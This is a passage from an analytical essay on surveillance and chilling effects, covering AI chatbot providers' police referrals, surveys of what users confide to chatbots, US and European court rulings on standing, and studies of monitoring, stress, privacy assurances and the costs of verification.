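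The scope of reporting then grew. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, then five children and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June but hadn't told the police, because her activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, OpenAI said it would refer the same account under its new protocol.

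OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes in more detail the monitoring that the Model Spec mentions. Staff who read a flagged conversation also consider the user's behaviour over time, and serious cases are investigated further. OpenAI notifies the police if there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but calls its criteria "flexible" because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date.

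There is a strong case for flexibility, as Tumbler Ridge shows. Dangerous people would also learn from a precise public threshold what to leave out. But flexibility means that a novelist, or someone venting about her boss, can't tell from the published policy whether staff will read her conversation.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't disclose which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. Two hundred referrals is roughly one for every 4 million weekly ChatGPT users, so an ordinary user's risk of a police visit is tiny. The chance that staff will read a user's conversation must be higher, since reviewers also read conversations they decide not to refer, but the announcement doesn't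 include a figure. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to particular statistics.

Individual cases probably influence people more than rates do. In September, Anthropic reported a woman in Florida who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that deputies arrested her and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary". Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. As written, that is broader than OpenAI's test, which mentions only an imminent risk of harm to others.

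The chilling effect of her arrest would be on people who use a chatbot as a diary for lawful but ugly thoughts, and who read about the arrest without knowing where the company draws the line. Deterring real threats, if she made one, isn't a chilling effect, because threats of that kind are a crime.

### Many people confide anyway

Surveys suggest that most users distrust chatbots but still tell them a great deal. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40. Even so, 47% discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% legal problems.

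DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo offers its own private chatbot, so it benefits when people worry about others, and it reported unweighted results from an online panel. Still, the finding is fairly strong evidence that fear has not silenced most users. A substantial minority seem to find a chatbot less inhibiting than a person.

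People may be this open partly because they don't know who can see their chats. Only 25% of DuckDuckGo's respondents knew that courts or police can obtain AI chats by subpoena, and 43% knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review and disclose them. More publicity about police referrals could therefore produce a chilling effect that the surveys don't yet show.

The design of chatbots also encourages disclosure. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examines how women ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Participants shared detailed information even though some feared surveillance and criminal charges. They wanted answers that fit their own situation, and they said the chatbots' follow-up questions made the exchange feel like a conversation with an attentive partner.

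None of this rules out some self-censorship. A woman who asks ChatGPT about headaches but not about an abortion counts in Tran and colleagues' survey as someone who discusses health. People who badly need advice may also give up some privacy for it, just as the claimant would mention her brother if the payment mattered enough. An effect as small as the one in Switzerland would be nearly impossible to detect in surveys like these. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users by Latzer and colleagues, before ChatGPT, between 20% and 45% reported holding back in various online activities because of surveillance. But they may not remember accurately how often they do.

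Tran and colleagues also tested what makes a use of chat data acceptable. Each participant rated 30 invented scenarios, which randomly varied who received the data, for what purpose and on what terms. Ratings showed no detectable difference between hospitals, technology companies and government agencies as recipients. Scenarios in which nobody had told users about the collection scored about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale than those in which users were asked for consent in advance. Informing users without asking for consent scored about as well as asking. The differences are small and the scenarios hypothetical, but the results suggest that people object to secrecy more consistently than to any particular recipient.

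### People who can't prove that anyone is watching

Someone who holds back because she suspects surveillance might ask a court to examine it. She then has to show that the surveillance affects her, and secrecy may make that impossible. American and European judges have dealt with this problem in very different ways.

To have *standing* to sue in an American federal court, a person must have an actual or imminent injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged an army programme that collected information about civilians' lawful political activities. They argued that its mere existence discouraged people from speaking and meeting. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four, because a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. The majority worried that courts would otherwise become permanent monitors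 of the executive's work, a role it thought belonged to Congress. Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that people shouldn't have to lose a job or a reputation before they could sue.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) went further. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Their work involved talking to people abroad who were likely targets, and some had started flying to meetings instead of phoning. The Court again ruled against them by five votes to four. It required an injury that was "certainly impending", and found that theirs depended on five uncertain steps:

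1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use this law rather than another power.
3. The special surveillance court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. It would capture the plaintiffs' own conversations.

If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Few lawyers would discuss a client's defence on a phone line if there were a one-in-three chance that the government was listening. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense tells people to expect.

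The plaintiffs had also pointed to the cost of their precautions, such as the flights. The majority answered that people can't create standing by harming themselves out of fear of a hypothetical harm, since anyone could then gain the right to sue by buying a plane ticket. It also rejected the idea that the government could privately tell a judge whether it was watching the plaintiffs, because a terrorist could then file a lawsuit to find out whether he was under surveillance.

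The majority has a point about evidence. Murray and colleagues quote the privacy scholar Daniel Solove on the difficulty of proving a chilling effect. If judges accept a person's word that she was chilled, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but she often cannot produce evidence of what she would otherwise have said. But the ruling can leave no one able to challenge secret surveillance. The government had assured the Court that it would notify criminal defendants when it used evidence from this surveillance, so that they could contest it. Later in 2013, it emerged that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants when evidence was derived from the surveillance.

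A leak could supply the missing proof. Snowden's documents included a secret order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it had standing and that the programme was unlawful. In 2021 another appeals court accepted that Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, had enough evidence of NSA interception to take the question of standing to trial. It still dismissed the case, because defending it would have exposed state secrets.

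In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that allowed secret interception of post and phone calls. They didn't claim that their own communications had been intercepted, but the European Court of Human Rights heard the case because secrecy could otherwise make surveillance impossible to challenge and leave the right to privacy without effect. The Court also held that the threat of surveillance itself interferes with free communication for everyone the law could apply to. The lawyers still lost, because the Court found Germany's safeguards adequate.

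*Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) turned this into a test. Roman Zakharov, who ran a publishing company, complained that Russian mobile operators had to install equipment giving the security service direct access to calls. Russian courts had rejected his case because he couldn't prove that anyone had tapped his phone. The European Court first found that the law could affect him, since it covered every mobile user. It then asked whether Russia gave him an effective way to challenge suspected surveillance. An applicant whose country offers one must show that his personal situation puts him at risk, but he doesn't have to if there is none, because widespread suspicion is then justified. The Court ruled unanimously in Zakharov's favor.

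This test fits the problem of unverifiable scope much better than the American test, because it requires less of people who have fewer ways to check. It also gives governments a reason to create independent complaint bodies. Its main drawback is that judges have to assess a system of surveillance in general, often from written rules, without knowing what happened to any particular person. Murray and colleagues add that even the European Court pays very little attention to the effects of mass surveillance on society as a whole.

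In an American federal court, the benefits claimant would probably fail without evidence that the office had forwarded her message or was about to. Her decision to leave out her brother wouldn't count as an injury, because the court would regard it as self-inflicted. In Europe she would have a better argument if the law allowed the office to share messages secretly and gave her no effective way to complain, but she would have to go through her national courts first. *Klass* and *Zakharov* concerned laws on secret interception, so neither judgment settles whether she could challenge, without proof, a fraud investigator's undeclared login to an office archive.

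## Anxiety, and whether assurances relieve it

A claimant who mentions her brother and then can't find out who has read the message may worry for months. This worry is a separate harm from a chilling effect, because people who wrote openly can suffer it too. An office that can't prove it keeps its promise will probably try to reassure claimants instead. Whether that helps depends on how much of the worry comes from uncertainty, and on whether people feel better when told that nothing is wrong.

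### Uncertainty and stress

In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues at University College London had 45 volunteers play 320 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, volunteers saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was under it. If there was, they got a painful electric shock to the hand, whatever they had guessed. The chance of a snake under a given rock ranged from 10% to 90% and changed without warning every 26 to 38 rounds, so volunteers had to keep re-estimating it.

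The researchers used each volunteer's guesses to estimate *p*, the chance of a shock she expected. They measured her uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50% and is the same at 10% as at 90%. Volunteers reported the most stress when they thought a shock was as likely as not. Their pupils also widened and they sweated more. Recent shocks raised reported stress too. Uncertainty about the next shock explained reported stress better than three rival measures did, but it was the best explanation for only an estimated 41% of the volunteers.

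If suspicion of an office worked the same way, weak reassurance would help the most unsure people least. An assurance that lowered a claimant's suspicion from 50% to 40% would reduce *p*(1 − *p*) only from 0.25 to 0.24, while one that lowered her suspicion from 10% to 4.5% would roughly halve *p*(1 − *p*), from 0.09 to 0.04. An accurate warning that raised her suspicion from 10% to 50% would make her feel much worse.

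This extrapolates a long way from a laboratory result. The volunteers learned within seconds whether a shock was coming, while the claimant may never learn who read her message. She also doesn't know what an investigation would involve, whereas the volunteers knew how bad the shock would be. They couldn't avoid it, but she can avoid the risk by leaving her brother out. Stress also seemed useful in the game, since volunteers whose stress followed their uncertainty more closely guessed better, but the claimant gets no feedback to learn from. De Berker and colleagues don't claim that chronic stress behaves like the short-term stress they measured.

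*Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, a 2026 laboratory study, also found stronger bodily responses to an uncertain stressor than to a standard stress test, but the two tasks differed in more than their uncertainty. Together, these experiments are decent evidence that uncertainty is stressful in itself over minutes, but they provide little evidence about its effects over months.

### Monitored workers

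Many employers record their workers' calls, keystrokes or location, so workplaces offer evidence about people who are monitored for longer. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples, totalling 23,461 workers. Monitored workers were more stressed, whatever the features of the monitoring. Their attitudes were better where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

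Openness appears to improve attitudes, but it may not be right to conclude that it doesn't relieve stress. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* by Ravid, White and colleagues, covered 73 samples. When it compared monitored with unmonitored workers, it took account of the monitoring's purpose, target and timing, but not its transparency, because the researchers saw no sound way to classify it as high or low. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.15 where employers monitored to assess performance and 0.19 where they gave no purpose. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is little sign that unexplained monitoring was more stressful.

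Ravid and colleagues use "transparency" to mean how much an employer tells workers about the monitoring, from nothing to every detail. A worker who has been told every detail may still be unable to check any of it. The better attitudes linked to transparency are therefore evidence for disclosure, but they don't show what verification would add.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) found a smaller correlation between monitoring and stress, 0.11, across 70 samples. If half of a group of workers were monitored, this would mean their average stress was about 0.22 standard deviations higher than that of the other half. The paper found essentially no relationship between monitoring and performance.

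Even this small correlation may not reflect an effect of monitoring. It was 0.16 in field studies and 0.00 in laboratory studies. Nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, while most field studies only surveyed or compared workers, and monitored jobs, such as those in call centres, could be more stressful for other reasons. Alternatively, a few minutes of monitoring in a laboratory may be too brief and unimportant to upset anyone.

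Siegel and colleagues also found a stronger link between monitoring and stress where the monitoring gave workers feedback (0.27) than where it didn't (−0.02). This counts somewhat against the view that monitored people suffer mainly from a lack of information. But workers learn from feedback how well they are doing, not who else sees their data.

Gao and Pan (2026), in *Algorithmic management and employees’ work withdrawal behavior*, surveyed 346 employees of internet companies in China about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign and evaluate work. Employees who reported more of it also reported more anxiety about AI, but the link was weaker among those who felt they understood how the software worked. For each extra point of algorithmic management on a seven-point scale, anxiety was 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale among employees who perceived low transparency, and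 0.38 points higher among those who perceived high transparency.

This is weak evidence that understanding a system makes it less frightening. Gao and Pan surveyed everyone only once, so calmer people may be more willing to say they understand. They also measured what employees felt they knew, not what employers had disclosed. Some of their anxiety questions were about finding AI hard to understand, which overlaps with not understanding the company's software, and none were about who might be watching.

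*Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time* (Batu, Alan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of app-based work and analyses 10,000 Reddit posts by drivers and couriers. Workers often wrote about opaque decisions with frustration or distrust. The paper gives the share of negative posts as 58% in one place and 49.6% in another, and both figures may overstate discontent because people with a grievance are more likely to post. Lasting harm from opaque systems is plausible, but Batu and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't demonstrate that opacity causes chronic stress or long-term psychological harm. They called for studies that follow the same workers over time.

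### An assurance of encryption in Kazakhstan

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether an assurance helps, an online survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Kazakhstan's authoritarian government has imprisoned critics and repeatedly intercepted internet traffic. For about three weeks in 2019, it made people install a certificate that let it decrypt what they sent through the country's largest internet provider.

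Karpa randomly assigned respondents to three groups. One read ordinary survey instructions, another also read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, and a third read that encryption kept their answers confidential. Everyone then got three politically sensitive questions and a harmless one about working more than 50 hours a week. They could answer "justified", "not justified" or "prefer not to answer", and the table shows how many people chose the last.

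| Is it justified … | Ordinary instructions | Surveillance reminder | Encryption assurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| to take part in protests for political change? | 28.6% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| to help Russia avoid Western sanctions? | 31.7% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| for Russia to invade Ukraine? | 31.6% | 34.8% | 32.3% |

On average, the reminder raised refusals by a statistically significant 3.3 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from the question about protests. Taken separately, the effect on the sanctions question wasn't significant and the effect on the Ukraine question was borderline. The reminder had no effect on the harmless question, so it didn't just make people less willing to answer anything. The effect is small, like those that Festic and colleagues found in Switzerland.

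The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among the third of respondents who followed foreign news, and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which opinions are dangerous. But people who followed only domestic news already refused more often, so the reminder may have had less room to change their behaviour.

The encryption assurance raised refusals by 0.3 points, a change far from statistically significant. With the reported standard error of 0.9 points, the assurance could still have reduced refusals by up to about 1.5 points. The true margin is probably wider, because each person answered three sensitive questions and the standard error appears to treat those answers as independent. Still, nearly a third of people refused each question, so a large drop in refusals would have been detectable.

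Perhaps a vague reminder that somebody may be watching worries people more than a factual account of what gets recorded. The Austrian students who learned about data collection, for instance, didn't change their behaviour significantly.

### Why the assurance may have failed

Karpa offers two explanations. One is loss aversion, in which people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. The other is that the encryption text was less striking than the warning and closer to ordinary instructions. The second is hard to rule out, and if it is right, the experiment is evidence about one mild paragraph more than about assurances in general.

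Respondents may also not have believed the assurance. They had good reason to be sceptical in a country where the government had decrypted its citizens' traffic. The survey company paid them by phone number, and people in Kazakhstan have to register their SIM cards with an identity document. Karpa didn't investigate what respondents thought when they read the assurance, so nobody knows how many dismissed it.

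People might also have accepted the claim if they could have checked it. A respondent can't tell from a questionnaire whether the company encrypts her answers or who holds the key. This explanation has different implications for an operator than plain disbelief does. If people distrust anything the survey company or the government says, a better-worded promise won't help, but a check that depends on neither might.

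The assurance may also have addressed the wrong fear. Encryption stops outsiders from reading an answer on its way to the survey company, but a respondent may be afraid of what the company will do with it afterwards. Even if the benefits office encrypted every message, its fraud team could still read them all, so proof of the encryption wouldn't and shouldn't calm the claimant. Operators can easily overlook this if they only offer assurances about the security they already have.

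Finally, an assurance can remind people of a danger they weren't thinking about. Someone who reads that her answers are safe from surveillance may start to wonder why the company felt it had to say so. The calming and alarming effects could then cancel out.

A survey experiment reported in *Is everything under control?* gives some support to this last idea. It asked 402 adults in Flanders, Belgium, about an invented government platform for exchanging personal data. One group read about a project that would give citizens control over their data, and saw a list of the data that authorities might share, including past contact with the criminal justice system. A second group did not get the text about control but did an exercise in which they chose which data to share with whom. A third group got both the text and the exercise.

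The group given only the text had the least trust in the platform. Respondents may have found the promise insincere or the list threatening. The group given both the text and the exercise had the most trust but also the most concerns about government data exchange. People who already distrusted the government reacted especially badly when either the text or the exercise was missing. Every group received at least one of the two, so the experiment can't show whether the text alone was worse than nothing. Some differences between the groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for respondents' characteristics.

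This is the closest any of these experiments comes to separating a promise from something people can do for themselves. But people can control which data they share without being able to verify that anyone respects their settings. The other experiments varied what people knew or were thinking about, or what somebody promised them. None gave participants a way to find out whether the promise was true. Karpa's conclusion that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance goes too far, because his experiment tested a paragraph about encryption, not a protection that respondents could inspect.

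### What verification costs

Unverifiable promises have costs even when the operator keeps them, but so does verification. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits office receives 100,000 messages a month, 2,000 of them from people who need to mention something sensitive. If doubts about the fraud team lead 3% of those people to leave it out, and each of these 60 people misses a $200 payment, claimants lose $12,000 a month.

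At the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, running the message sorter in a protected enclave would cost about $1,700 a month more than running it on a graphics chip. If an auditor also traced 3,000 messages once a year, at ten minutes each and $60 an hour, that would add $30,000 a year, or $2,500 a month. Together the two measures would cost $4,200 a month, so at least 21 of the 60 claimants would have to speak up because of them before claimants gained more than the office spent.

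Nobody knows whether verification would persuade 21 of the claimants or none. The calculation also leaves out worry, and cases where far more than $200 is at stake, such as a claimant who doesn't mention a violent partner. But it does show that the office has little financial reason to verify, since it would have to pay for the verification and it saves the $12,000 that claimants miss out on. A city that wants its benefits office to be verifiable will probably have to require and fund verification.

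Verification can also expose the people it is meant to protect. If the office secretly forwarded 10 messages a month to the fraud team, an auditor who read 3,000 messages to check for this would see far more private messages than the team did that month. Software that counts forwarded messages without displaying them avoids most of this exposure and should be the default.

Gaming the system is less of a worry with scope claims than with other information. A claimant who knows which words make a message urgent can use them to jump the queue, but knowing who received her message doesn't help her do that. That knowledge could help a dishonest claimant confirm that investigators aren't reading what she writes, but the office already gave her that advantage when it promised not to pass messages on. If the office considers the advantage too great, it should change the promise instead of making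 it hard to check.

The most serious drawback of assurances is that they can reassure people who have no good reason to be reassured. In the Belgian experiment, the exercise had no effect on anyone's data, yet the groups that did it trusted the platform more than the group that only read about control. *Is everything under control?* also cites research by Brandimarte and colleagues on Facebook, where settings for who could see a post made users feel more in control, although they still had little say over what advertisers received. The paper also cites Van Ooijen and Vrabec, who note that users may take the mere presence of a privacy policy to mean that a company won't share their data, even if the policy doesn't promise that.

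For the claimant, misplaced trust could be much worse than worry. In the earlier example, an investigation would harm her 50 times as much as mentioning her brother would help. An assurance that persuaded 100 people like her to mention a guest would therefore do more harm than good if it led to more than two investigations. An office that measures its success by how relaxed claimants feel could encourage the disclosures that hurt them. A better aim is for claimants to feel safe if, and only if, the office keeps its promise.

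### Separating assurance from verification

An experiment could test for this. Researchers would pay people to play claimants in an online game. Each player would read a description of a household with a brother on the sofa, then write to a benefits office. Because the researchers invented the brother, they would know who had left him out, which they couldn't learn from a survey of real claimants.

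A player would earn $1 for mentioning the brother but lose $10 if the office forwarded her message to its fraud team. Mentioning him is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of forwarding is below 10%. The researchers would truthfully tell all players that one office in five forwards messages, so a careful player with no other information would leave him out.

They would then randomly assign players to four groups:

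| What players receive before writing | What the group is for |
| --- | --- |
| No statement about the fraud team | A baseline |
| A promise that the fraud team can't read messages, which every office makes, honest or not | The effect of an assurance |
| The same promise with a long technical explanation that players can't check | The effect of a more impressive assurance |
| The same promise, and an accurate log showing who received a test message | The effect of being able to verify |

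The third group deals with Karpa's concern that one text may just be more striking than another. The fourth group's log could resemble CORDE's declarations, which users can read. A player would send a harmless test message, see who received it and then decide what to write. This works only if the dishonest offices in the game forward every message, including harmless ones. In a later version, those offices could forward only messages about lodgers, to test whether players trust a clean result too much.

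A useful check would make players mention the brother more often to honest offices and less often to dishonest ones, whereas a merely persuasive promise would make them mention him more often to both. The researchers should compare the two rates, because an average across all offices could look encouraging even if the promise mainly misled people. They should also ask players how anxious they feel before and after, and record who opened the log, since some may relax just because a log exists. A fifth group could learn that a charity had read the log for them, which is closer to how most claimants would rely on a check.

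The number of players needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If 30% of players would otherwise leave the brother out, the researchers would need about 3,500 players per group, all writing to honest offices, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 27%. They would need only about 290 per group to detect a drop to 20%.

Losing $10 in a game is far less serious than facing a fraud investigation, so a good result would justify a trial with a real service. For instance, a debt advice charity could make the same promise of confidentiality to all its clients and give a random half of them a log of everyone who opens their messages. After three months, it could compare how much the two groups had disclosed and how much they worried about who was reading their messages.
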